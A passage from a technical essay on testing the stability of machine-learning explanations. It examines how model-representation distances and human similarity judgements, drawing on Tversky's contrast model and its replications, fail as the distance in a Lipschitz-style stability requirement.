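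Hidden layers retain more of the reasoning, but not in proportion to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input, an easy one that depends on a simple linear rule and a hard one that depends on a complicated nonlinear rule. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before its answers, the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. If yes and no are equally common, a change in the hard answer moves the representation only about a third as far as a change in the easy answer. A stability test that used this distance would count two inputs as fairly similar even when the network gave them opposite answers to the hard question. Training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap, so the distance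 partly reflects the order in which the network learned the questions.

Model distance can even change while the model's function stays the same. Replacing one hidden unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original's outgoing weight, leaves every output and input gradient unchanged. But a change in that unit now counts ten times in the squared distance.

Ordinary retraining has a similar effect. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained chest X-ray models that differed only in their random seed. Two models trained on diagnostic labels shared 6% to 10% of an image's nearest neighbours. With other training methods, such as matching X-rays to their written reports, the overlap was 41% to 80%. Accuracy does not explain the difference, since in one set of models label training was the second most accurate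 of five methods but gave the lowest overlap.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that an explanation concerns one particular model, which may have its own neighbours. But then a hospital that retrained its model with a new seed would change which patients must receive matching explanations. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared 18 public models, which on average shared only 9% of the ten nearest neighbours of a chest X-ray. Yet a diagnostic classifier built on one model kept 98.7% of its original AUC when run on another, using a simple linear conversion between the two models' representations fitted on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays. The models held much the same usable information but placed the X-rays at different distances from one another.

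### Scanners and captions

Suppose a model places two X-rays of equally healthy lungs far apart because different scanners took them. The representation score then has a large denominator, so an explanation can shift from the lungs to the edge of the picture and still pass the test.

X-ray models' representations contain information about the scanner. In the study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, a linear classifier used these representations to identify the manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of images. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. This doesn't show that scanner information determines the distances between images, but *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) gives some reason to think it can. Every model it tested did little better than chance at retrieving matching CT scans. The paper's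 explanation is that scanner, scanning protocol and patient demographics can dominate the distances, so that the nearest scans share these instead of clinical findings.

Comparison with doctors supports the same conclusion. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues showed a radiologist 300 sets of three chest X-rays and asked which of two was clinically more similar to the third. The 18 public models matched the radiologist's choice in 43% to 51% of the sets, and none did reliably better than chance. Seven models trained on clinical findings did no better. A second radiologist judged 100 of the sets and agreed with the first on 73, so the question was hard, but the two radiologists partly shared a notion of similarity.

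If the model's decision depends on the scanner, a flipped explanation may be faithful, and the fault is then the model's. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined a similar case in PubMedCLIP, a medical image model. They split its similarity scores into contributions from pairs of image features and found that it rated two COVID-positive X-rays as similar because both carried text annotations. A classifier built on the model had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but in the more varied of its two image collections it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative cases as positive. Faithful attribution maps for this classifier would highlight the text in both X-rays. The pair would pass a test based on model distance, and a doctor looking at the maps would discover the flaw.

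This defence fails when the scanner affects the representation but not the decision. A pneumonia classifier may use only directions in the representation that are unrelated to the scanner. The two X-rays are then alike in everything that affects its decision, so an explanation that flips between them is wrong, but the representation score does not penalise it. The output score would, because the logits barely differ, but it would also penalise a correct explainer whenever two cases reach the same logit for different reasons.

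### Metamers and missed lesions

A model can also treat inputs that people easily tell apart as the same. *MAME* uses the term "metamers" for physically different inputs that a given system processes as equivalent, and proposes a way to explore them with human feedback.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated model metamers from white noise. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at a chosen stage, then adjusted the noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activations. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Participants then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Feather and colleagues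 chose this task over asking whether two images looked identical because people can notice differences that don't matter for recognition. If a model shared human invariances for recognising objects, participants should therefore be able to categorise its metamers correctly.

Across ten vision networks, people recognised metamers less often at each successive stage and were close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many metamers from the late stages looked like noise. The pattern was the same for two speech networks, where listeners had to identify a word out of 793, and for four vision networks trained without labels. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the right label when small changes are made to mislead it, made metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise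 than photographs. When people couldn't recognise a metamer, other networks often couldn't either, which suggests that many of these mergers are specific to one model.

The model distance between a photograph and its metamer is almost zero at the matched stage, so the representation score requires nearly identical explanations for the two. Grad-CAM would meet this requirement if applied at that stage or a later one, because its heat map depends only on the activations there and on the layers that follow. It would highlight the same region in the photograph and in the noise-like metamer. A gradient map also depends on the earlier layers, where the two inputs still differ, so the maps for the two inputs could correctly differ and therefore fail the requirement.

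Metamers made from white noise are too far from the photograph in raw distance to be among the slightly noisy neighbours that Agarwal and colleagues used. They matter to anyone who would also use model distance to choose the neighbours.

Some mergers do involve small changes. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, added faint patterns to chest X-rays and tested whether a linear classifier could detect them from the representations of five vision transformers. These networks compute a vector for each patch of an image and one summary vector for the whole image. When the pattern was a fine mesh 32 pixels wide, resembling early lung scarring, classifiers using the summary vector had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.53, close to guessing. Classifiers using the vectors of the affected patches, from the same run of the network,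 had an AUC of at least 0.999. The effect was milder for real lesions. With one model's summary vector, the AUC for detecting lung nodules was 0.854 for larger nodules and 0.611 for smaller ones.

A linear classifier's failure suggests that the lesion contributes little to the distance between two summary vectors, though it doesn't prove that the vectors are identical. If a diagnosis relies on the summary vector alone, a faithful explanation may hardly change when a small nodule appears. The explainer's good stability score would then be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model had missed the nodule.

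### Which layer's distance should count

The results for metamers and lesions depend on where in the network one measures distance. Metamers from early stages still look much like the original photograph, so early distances remain close to raw distances. In a feedforward network, which passes information only forwards, inputs that merge at one stage cannot separate later, so more inputs count as the same at later layers. Agarwal and colleagues' formulas don't specify which layer to use. For logistic regression, their "representation" was the linear output before the final probabilities, so RRS and ROS used the same quantity and differed only in whether they took percentages.

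A reasonable rule is to measure similarity in the layer from which the model computes its decision. If a classifier uses only the summary vector, distinctions present only in the final patch vectors can't affect its answer, whereas a system that locates lesions from the patches needs those distinctions. But Lampinen and colleagues measured the layer from which their network computed its answers, and distances in that layer still gave too little weight to the hard question. A tester could correct for this by weighting each entry of the representation by its effect on the class score. But those weighted entries would be contributions to the score, which is a form of attribution, so the test would compare one explanation with another.

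### Reviews with the same label

A cruder rule avoids the choice of layer by counting any two inputs with the same label as similar. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, applied it to film reviews. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP attributions of pairs of reviews with the same label, positive or negative. They interpret a score near 1 as consistent reasoning and one near 0 as inconsistent. On short test reviews, three older language models scored 0.11 (BERT), 0.20 (RoBERTa) and 0.006 (DistilBERT).

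A faithful explainer should produce low scores here. If one favourable review praises the acting and another praises the script, the explanations should highlight different words. A model that gave both reviews the same explanation would be ignoring their content.

The score also depends on how the two lists of word scores are matched, and Sakib and colleagues give no rule for this. Suppose that in each of the reviews "Superb acting" and "Clever script", the first word scores 0.5 and the second 0.4. The explanations have a cosine similarity of 1 if the scores are matched by position, but 0 if they are matched by word, because the reviews share no words. Neither value measures whether the model reasoned consistently.

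Sakib and colleagues also replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, which lowered BERT's score from 0.110 to 0.095. They computed the average score among the paraphrased reviews and compared it with the average among the originals, so the drop doesn't show whether any one review kept its explanation. Comparing each review with its own paraphrase would have been a sound stability test, since the two mean nearly the same thing.

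*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* avoids the problem by comparing repeated runs on a single input. For two features whose scores have distributions p and q across the runs, the separation is

d(p, q) = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher of the two curves).

It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that stay separated by at least a chosen threshold, which is 0.9 in the paper's experiments. Two bell-shaped distributions of equal width meet that threshold when their averages are at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Loan applicant x, with average scores of 0.60 and 0.40, would meet it if each score's standard deviation between runs were at most about 0.075.

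The experiments ran each explainer 50 times on 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on every case in two of the datasets, where its scores hardly varied between runs, and on 74% and 96% of cases in the other two. The paper warns that an explainer can get a perfect score by repeatedly producing the same arbitrary but distinct numbers, and that a faithful one can score badly when two features matter almost equally. The rejected applicant also couldn't learn from a perfect score whether the bank's reasons apply to a friend with similar finances, because that requires comparing two people.

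## Asymmetry and the rules of distance

Euclidean distance obeys the three rules of a metric, whether a tester computes it between pixels or hidden layers. For decades most psychologists assumed that human judgement obeys them too, and modelled objects as points in a space, with the distance between two points as their perceived dissimilarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that this assumption is wrong. If so, the formula in the stability requirement may not work when a tester replaces the usual distance with human dissimilarity, d_H.

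Tversky criticised some of the rules more than others. He called the first, which concerns identical things, only "somewhat problematic". People do not always recognise two identical stimuli as the same, and how often they do depends on the stimulus. In some recognition experiments, people mistook an object for a different one more often than they identified it correctly.

Tversky considered the symmetry of similarity "apparently false". A statement of similarity has a subject and a referent, and people don't treat the two as interchangeable. They say that an ellipse is like a circle, or that a son resembles his father, and seldom the reverse.

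Tversky adapted an example from William James to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky admitted that such examples do not strictly refute the rule, but he thought they made it a poor foundation for a theory.

### The contrast model

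Tversky's alternative describes each object as a set of features. Write A for the features of object a and B for those of object b. Then A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. A function f gives each set a weight according to its salience, which depends on things like intensity and familiarity. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

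The numbers θ, α and β are zero or greater and vary with the task. In the question "How similar is a to b?", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky assumed that people attend more to the subject's features than to the referent's, which makes α larger than β. *Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978) gives the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because it shares most of its features with the real one, while a real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks.

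Suppose that North Korea and China share features with a total weight of 4, that North Korea has features of its own with a weight of 2, and that China's own features weigh 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the scores are:

- North Korea to China: 4 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2
- China to North Korea: 4 − 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = −1.2

China's many distinctive features count more heavily when China is the subject than when it is the referent. The scale has no natural zero, so the negative score does not mean "less than no similarity".

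The model predicts symmetry if the two objects are equally salient or if α equals β. Tversky expected the weights to be equal when people are asked how similar two things are to each other. With both weights at 0.5, the two countries score 0 in either direction.

### Ratings of countries, then and now

Tversky and Gati tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. For each of the 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first.

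Preferring a phrasing is different from judging similarity, so two other groups of 77 students rated how similar the countries in each pair were on a 20-point scale. Each group saw a given pair in only one order. Ratings were on average 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first. The difference was about one point for China and North Korea, but was slightly reversed for West Germany and Austria. Tversky and Gati described their effects as relatively small and thought that symmetry might still be a good first approximation.

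Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend this result in *Asymmetries of comparison* but could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated pairs of countries and pairs of animals, including five of the original country pairs. The order of the items in a pair made no reliable difference, even when the question named a dimension, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?" In a second experiment, 261 students rated the similarity or difference of 30 varied pairs, such as a zebra and a skunk, and their ratings again showed no asymmetry.

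An asymmetry appeared only in a third experiment, in which each person rated both directions of a pair, one immediately after the other. The experiment used the 12 pairs for which earlier participants agreed most on which item was more prominent. Similarity averaged 4.22 on a 9-point scale with the less prominent item first and 3.97 with the more prominent item first, and the difference was in the predicted direction for 9 of the 12 pairs. People who answer the same question twice with the names swapped may suspect that their answers should differ, so this design could create some of the asymmetry it measures.

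The largest test is Klein and colleagues' (2018). *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 psychological findings with participants from many sites. For this finding, 3,549 people rated similarity using the original design. Klein and colleagues took each person's average rating with the prominent country second and subtracted the average with it first. The standardised effect was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04), compared with 0.48 in the original study. Another 3,582 people rated how different the countries were, and order had almost no effect on those ratings either (0.03).

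| Study | Scale | Directions each person rated | Asymmetry in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | 20 points | One | 0.42 |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries only | 9 points | One | 0.09 |
| Aguilar and Medin, animals only | 9 points | One | 0.00 |
| Aguilar and Medin, 30 varied pairs | 9 points | One | −0.06 |
| Aguilar and Medin, 12 selected pairs | 9 points | Both | 0.25 |
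| Klein and colleagues, countries | 20 points | One | −0.01 |

In the large replication, people who received one version of the questionnaire gave ratings about 1.3 points higher than people who received the other, which Klein and colleagues attribute to procedure. This gap is three times the size of the original asymmetry, but it can't have hidden one, because people who rate everything higher do so in both directions of comparison, and the difference cancels. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists Klein and colleagues' study as the only replication of *Studies of Similarity* and marks it as failed. The atlas doesn't include Aguilar and Medin's experiments, which used different materials but had similar results.

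A defender of the contrast model could reply that the later participants didn't find the "prominent" items prominent. Aguilar and Medin's second experiment gives this some support, since only 70% of people on average agreed on the more prominent item, and this measure barely correlated with the preferred phrasing. But when some participants in the same experiment listed the features they had in mind, they listed more distinctive features for the subject of a comparison than for the referent, as Tversky's account requires. The ratings were equal despite this difference in attention.

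### Where asymmetry survives

Other tasks give Tversky more support. In one, 32 people saw two letters flash up on a noisy screen and judged whether they were identical. One letter of each pair was a standard they knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky also reanalysed older data in which 598 people judged pairs of Morse signals. In 336 of the 555 comparisons between signals of different length, people confused the two more often when the shorter came first, and in 181 they did so less often.

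Familiarity can also produce asymmetry. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* reports an experiment in which people rated pairs of colour patches before and after an unrelated task that showed some colours ten times as often as others. Their ratings were significantly more asymmetric after the task.

Figurative comparisons are probably the clearest case of asymmetry. In *Salience, Similes, and the Asymmetry of Similarity*, Ortony, Vondruska and colleagues (1985) trace asymmetry to shared features that are more salient in one thing than in the other. Tversky's formula counts shared features the same in both directions. Sermons and sleeping pills both induce drowsiness, but this is far more salient for the pills, so "Sermons are like sleeping pills" makes sense and the reverse is puzzling. They predict much stronger asymmetry for similes than for literal comparisons, and report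 evidence from their studies that unequal salience is at least part of the cause.

Comparing two loan applicants or two chest X-rays is a literal comparison between members of one category, so the country ratings are the closest evidence. In the large replication, the upper end of the confidence interval is a twelfth of the original effect. For ratings of this kind, a tester can treat d_H as symmetric until someone shows otherwise in the domain being tested. There is less reason to assume symmetry when a test measures similarity by how often people confuse two things.

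### How geometric models answer

Even a real asymmetry would not rule out an underlying distance. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, sets out the reply that Nosofsky gave in 1991, using a model that Holman had proposed earlier:

p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)].

Here p(i, j) is the observed closeness of i to j, s is a symmetric similarity, and F is any increasing function. The terms r(i) and c(j) are biases of the individual items, r(i) for i as the subject and c(j) for j as the referent. The asymmetry then comes from these biases, and the similarity between the items can stay symmetric.

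Tversky's own model has this form if the weights of separate features simply add up. In the example, North Korea's features have a total weight of 6 and China's a total of 10. Let D be the weight of everything the two countries do not share, which is 2 + 6 = 8. D obeys all the rules of a metric on sets of features. With the same θ, α and β, the contrast model becomes

S(a, b) = −D(a, b) + 0.2f(A) + 0.8f(B).

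From North Korea to China this gives −8 + 1.2 + 8 = 1.2, and in reverse it gives −8 + 2 + 4.8 = −1.2, the same scores as before. Each asymmetric score combines an ordinary distance with a bonus that depends mostly on the referent's salience.

This reading can be tested. If F leaves its input unchanged, and the similarity of a to b exceeds that of b to a by 2, and the similarity of b to c exceeds that of c to b by 3, then the similarity of a to c must exceed that of c to a by 5. Item biases alone could not explain data that broke this pattern, and Johannesson notes that Nosofsky discussed cases that biases cannot describe.

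Johannesson's version has only one bias for each item, its prominence. It multiplies a symmetric similarity by the referent's prominence and divides it by the subject's. Six people rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries, and the model described their ratings with an average error of 0.043, against 0.154 for a model with no asymmetry. This suggests strong asymmetry, but Johannesson estimated the prominences from the same ratings, so the good fit doesn't show that fame or familiarity caused the differences in prominence. In a second study with colours, the estimated prominences did not peak at pure red, although they should have if the best example of a colour were the most prominent.

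Krumhansl's 1978 reply keeps the distance and adds a term for how crowded the space is around each item. Two items in a crowded region seem less similar than two items the same distance apart in a sparse one. Judgements become asymmetric if crowding around the subject counts more than crowding around the referent. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, questioned the evidence from letter and digit recognition. Those studies had not varied density directly, so other properties of the characters could explain the results.

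Violations of the triangle inequality have a simpler remedy. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 1, Cuba and Russia as 1, and Jamaica and Russia as 10. These ratings violate the inequality because 10 is more than 1 + 1. Adding 8 to every rating gives 9, 9 and 18, which satisfy it. A large enough constant always works because it adds twice to the sum of the two smaller ratings and only once to the largest. Psychologists can add such a constant because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary.

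### What the stability requirement does to human judgements

The remedies that save a psychological model do not automatically save a stability test. The psychological studies do not discuss such tests, so what follows is a derivation from the definitions and not an experimental finding. Suppose the explanation distance d_E is a metric, and the requirement covers every ordered pair of inputs:

d_E(e(x), e(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

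Let d be human dissimilarity, with no assumption that it obeys any rule of distance.

1. The requirement also covers the pair in reverse, so d_E(e(y), e(x)) ≤ L · d(y, x).
2. Since d_E is symmetric, both lines limit the same quantity. The two explanations can differ by at most L times the smaller of d(x, y) and d(y, x), and the larger number has no effect.
3. Since d_E obeys the triangle inequality, the explanations of x and z can differ by at most the difference between those of x and y plus the difference between those of y and z. That sum is at most L · [d(x, y) + d(y, z)].
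4. The same holds for longer chains. The limit for any two inputs is therefore L times the length of the shortest chain between them, counting the smaller of the two directed values at each link.

The length of the shortest chain is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, even if the human judgements have neither property. An explainer meets the original requirement exactly when it meets the one based on shortest chains, so a requirement of this form cannot express asymmetries or violations of the triangle inequality in the judgements a tester collects.

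Tversky's ratio model illustrates the asymmetric case. This variant divides the weight of the shared features by that weight plus αf(A−B) + βf(B−A). Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so 1 minus the score can serve as a dissimilarity. With the earlier weights, the dissimilarity is 0.41 from North Korea to China and 0.57 from China to North Korea. If L is 1, explanations for the two countries may differ by at most 0.41, and the larger figure has no effect.

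In the broken triangle, explanations for Jamaica and Russia may differ by at most 2L, although the distance people directly judge between the two countries would allow 10L. The limit would still be 2L if people judged that distance to be 1,000.

Adding 8 to every judgement removes the conflict but makes the test too lenient. The limits become 9L, 9L and 18L, so explanations for Jamaica and Cuba, which people find very similar, may differ nine times as much as before. A Lipschitz ratio requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which ordinary similarity ratings lack.

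Chains are most damaging when people see no difference between neighbours. Suppose a loan officer gives a dissimilarity of 0 to any two applicants who differ only by £10 in income. Two thousand such steps lead from £30,000 to £50,000. Each pair of neighbours must receive identical explanations, so the applicants at the two ends must as well, however different the officer considers them.

The chain constrains the explanations only if the tester applies the requirement to the applicants in between. A test on a handful of real cases may include no such chain, while a test that covers every possible income includes all of them. Comparing only pairs with the same prediction breaks a chain where the prediction changes but leaves the rest intact. Limiting the test to a small neighbourhood doesn't break the chain if the tester repeats the test at every point along it.

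The Jamaica example compares Jamaica with Cuba by geography, but Cuba with Russia by politics. If the tester uses the same basis for every comparison, at least one of these two short distances becomes long, and the triangle inequality may hold. This is a good reason to state the purpose of a comparison before collecting ratings, though people's judgements also shift with the other items on the list.

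### Fixed reference cases

If asymmetry in the ratings is unwanted, the cheapest solution is to ask how similar two cases are to each other, which gives neither of them the role of subject. If the tester believes that the direction means something, the requirement has to stop covering both directions. One way is to choose a set of reference cases and compare each remaining case, or variant, with a reference in one direction only. Write d(x → r) for the dissimilarity when people judge how similar variant x is to reference r. The test then requires

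d_E(e(x), e(r)) ≤ L · d(x → r)

and never asks for the judgement from r to x. The second step of the derivation no longer applies, because only one judgement limits each pair.

In the example with countries, the test allows a difference of 0.41 when China is the reference, the same as the two-way requirement, and 0.57 when North Korea is the reference. The permitted difference therefore depends on which case is the reference, as it should if similarity is asymmetric.

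A lender might use as its reference an ordinary applicant with an income of £30,000 and no missed payments. A variant with three jobs and a past bankruptcy has many salient features that the reference lacks. Under the contrast model, people will judge this variant less similar to the reference than the reference is to the variant. The one-way test therefore allows the larger difference between their explanations, while a two-way requirement would allow only the smaller. For a plain variant with few features of its own, the one-way test already sets the smaller limit, so the two tests agree.

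People find this direction natural when the reference is a typical case. In experiments by Rosch that Tversky describes, they preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103", and they placed an unusual item closer to a typical one than the typical item to the unusual one. The medoids that Vascotto and colleagues use to represent clusters of records could serve as references for tabular data. The local Lipschitz score can also become a one-way test if the tester computes it only at the reference cases and judges each neighbour against them.

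Reference cases also save human effort. A thousand cases form 999,000 ordered pairs. If ten are references and each of the others is assigned to one, people need to make only 990 judgements. But the test constrains pairs of variants less tightly. Two variants of the same reference, x and y, may have explanations that differ by up to L · [d(x → r) + d(y → r)], even if people would call the two nearly identical. The references also need sound explanations, since the test only compares variants with them.

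Violations of the triangle inequality remain a problem whenever two comparisons share a case. If Cuba is the reference for both Jamaica and Russia, the explanations for Jamaica and Russia can still differ by at most 2L. The same limit applies if Jamaica and Russia are both references and the tester compares Cuba with each. Comparing Cuba with only one of them removes this limit, but then the test no longer checks one of the two similarities that people see.

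## Context and structure in human similarity

In Tversky's example, Jamaica is like Cuba and Cuba was once like Russia, yet Jamaica does not seem like Russia. This stops being puzzling once someone points out that the first pair is alike in location and the second in politics. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that every statement of similarity depends on the respect in which two things are compared, such as colour, function or role. Any two things are alike in some respect, so "similar" conveys little until the speaker says which.

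Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) illustrate the objection in *Respects for Similarity*. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are avid chess players. Once she has said that, the word "similar" adds nothing. Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack" and compared it to motion, which also needs a frame of reference.

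Counting shared properties does not avoid the objection, because the count has no natural end. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (1997), Gentner and Markman note that a spider's web and a fishing net both trap their prey, but both are also smaller than the Taj Mahal and the Kremlin. Similarly, two loan applicants who both earn less than £1 million also both earn less than £1,000,001, and so on. Tversky's contrast model addresses this by weighting features differently, but then the choice of features and weights explains the result. Tversky wrote that people first extract a limited set of features relevant to the task.

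The stability requirement also does not specify in what respect inputs must be similar. A tester who uses pixel distance has chosen to compare brightness at each position, usually without saying so.

### How a comparison selects its respects

Medin and colleagues took the objection seriously but thought it went too far. People do understand each other when they call two things similar without saying how. They argued that this works because comparing two things settles, in a fairly regular way, which properties count.

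In their first experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of simple drawings had in common and how they differed. One drawing in each pair was often ambiguous. One shape, for example, had three prongs and a bump that could pass for a fourth. Some students saw it beside a shape with exactly three prongs, others beside one with exactly four. Across 17 such sets, an average of 15.75 students per set described the ambiguous drawing in the way that fitted its companion, such as by giving it three prongs when it appeared beside the three-pronged shape, and 4.86 described it in the other way. In four further sets, where the drawings were unambiguous, students more often mentioned the features that distinguished the drawing from its companion.

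In a second experiment, 36 students rated the similarity of word pairs, such as chocolate bars and popcorn, and listed what the two had in common. Being sold in cinemas was by far the most common answer when people compared candy bars with popcorn, but nobody mentioned it when Medin and colleagues informally asked people to list the properties of candy bars alone. Some students also crossed out a rating and wrote another, which was higher in 22 cases and lower in 12. This weakly suggests that they kept finding new things in common.

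The third experiment tested whether a second comparison changes the first. Sixty-three students rated similarity from 1 to 9, either for one pair at a time or for two pairs that shared a word.

| Pair | Rated alone | Rated beside the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| skin and bark | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| skin and hair | 4.7 | 5.5 |

On their own, sunrise and sunset seem like opposites. Next to "sunbeam", what they share becomes more noticeable, and the order of the two pairs' similarity ratings reverses. These are the most striking cases, and the order reversed in only two of the eight sets with opposites and two of the 30 sets with metaphors. The averages moved less, with opposites rising from 4.5 to 5.5 and the words they competed with from 5.0 to 5.3. Medin and colleagues admit that they did not predict the exact pattern for the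 metaphors.

They conclude that similarity changes with context but is "systematically fixed in context". They also think Goodman's account leaves out how people combine several respects into one judgement, and that this combining makes similarity useful. Someone who knows only that two snakes have the same colour can infer very little about the second from the first. If the snakes are alike in many ways and the first has a dangerous bite, the second probably does too.

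This is a good defence of similarity as a subject for psychology, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use similarity ratings in a stability test, because the respect that a comparison selects can differ from one pair to the next. Medin and colleagues cite an older study in which Charles Fillmore rated the similarity of verbs and gave reasons. He found "acquit" similar to "clear" because they are synonyms, "acquit" similar to "convict" because they are alternatives of the same kind, and "apologize" similar to "forgive" because one has the other as its goal. All three ratings use the same scale but measure different relations. A tester who asks loan officers "How similar are these two applicants?" may also collect ratings that are based on different respects.

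Stating a purpose helps because it changes which properties people consider. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar in the context of pets than with no context.

### The diagnosticity effect and its retest

Tversky proposed, in his diagnosticity principle, that features that help sort the items on display into groups become more salient and so count for more in judgements of similarity. In his best-known demonstration, people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argued that the first set divides naturally by political system, which at the time put Austria with Sweden, and the second by geography, which puts Austria with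 Hungary.

These figures have a simpler possible explanation. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face is most like a frowning one, and the other half think it is most like a smiling one. If the choices are one frown and two smiles, the frown gets 50% of the votes and the smiles split the rest, perhaps 25% each. If the choices are two frowns and one smile, the original frown drops to about 25% because the two frowns now split the votes that went to one. The result looks like a diagnosticity effect, although nobody has changed their mind about how similar any two faces are. Norway may have drawn votes from Sweden in the same way, an effect economists call substitution.

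Rankings can separate the two explanations. If people rank all three choices, the tester can check whether they place the frown above the smile, and a second frown does not affect that order by drawing choices away. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, used this method in a preregistered retest, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Participants first chose the most similar item, as in Tversky's studies, and then ranked all three. The table gives the shift between the two versions of each set in percentage points, with positive numbers in the direction Tversky predicted.

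| Sample | Items | People | Shift in first choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students | Faces | 254 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| American online workers | Faces | 202 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Dutch students | Countries | 198 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| American online workers | Countries | 201 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Evers and Lakens give the overall shift in first choices as 4.75%, although a plain average of the four samples is 6.9%. Both are well below Tversky's original shifts of 32 and 38 points for faces and about 12 for countries. In the rankings, the effect nearly vanished, averaging about 0.4 points over all 40 comparisons (one for each face sample and 19 for each country sample). The combined standardised effect of 0.09 was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.25).

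Evers and Lakens could not explain why the American workers who judged faces were an exception. This result may be a false positive, or the effect may exist only when people can see the relevant features rather than recall them. An earlier experiment with geometric shapes, which also used rankings, found the predicted order in 55% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For judgements that rely on knowledge, such as those about countries, little evidence suggests that a third item changes which of two others people find closer. A tester should still collect rankings instead of first choices, because substitution distorts first choices whether or not the diagnosticity effect is real.

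### Choices that run in a circle

Context can matter even when only two options are on display. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, showed 58 students a wedge-shaped figure and asked which of two others was more like it. The figures varied in size, colour and angle. Each alternative differed from the standard by one step on one dimension, two steps on another and three on the third:

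| Alternative | Size | Colour | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B is much closer than A in angle, C is much closer than B in colour, and A is much closer than C in size. Someone who focuses mainly on the dimension on which the two options differ most will prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Twenty-five of the 58 students chose in this circle more often than not, and another eight followed the opposite circle. If students had chosen at random, about 15 would have followed either circle.

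No fixed set of dissimilarities can produce these choices, because B would have to be closer to the standard than A, C closer than B, and A closer than C. A Lipschitz bound needs one number for each pair, and for these students that number depended on the other option on the screen. However, Goldstone and colleagues had adjusted the figures for each student during 144 earlier trials so that the three dimensions mattered about equally. In pilot tests without this adjustment, they found no circles. Everyday cases are rarely so evenly balanced, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

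The same paper also varied a third option in sets of faces and shapes. This changed students' choices by only about two percentage points, and partly in the opposite direction from what Tversky's grouping account predicts.

### Attention weights

Robert Nosofsky's 1986 answer to the effects of context was to keep distance but let attention stretch or shrink its dimensions. In a simple version, the dissimilarity between x and y is

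d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

where each term is the difference on one dimension and w is the attention that dimension receives. A change of context changes the weights and leaves the positions of the items alone. As long as the weights stay fixed and above zero, d is a metric.

The loan example already used such weights when it counted £10,000 of income as 1 and a missed payment as 5, though there they appeared to be a choice of units. On Nosofsky's account, the weights describe what the person judging attends to, so they should depend on the purpose of the comparison. An officer who wants to know whether applicants can afford the repayments would give income more weight than an officer who wants to know whether they will pay on time. A tester could estimate the weights from officers' judgements instead of inventing them. But one set of weights can't reproduce circular choices,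 which require weights that change from pair to pair.

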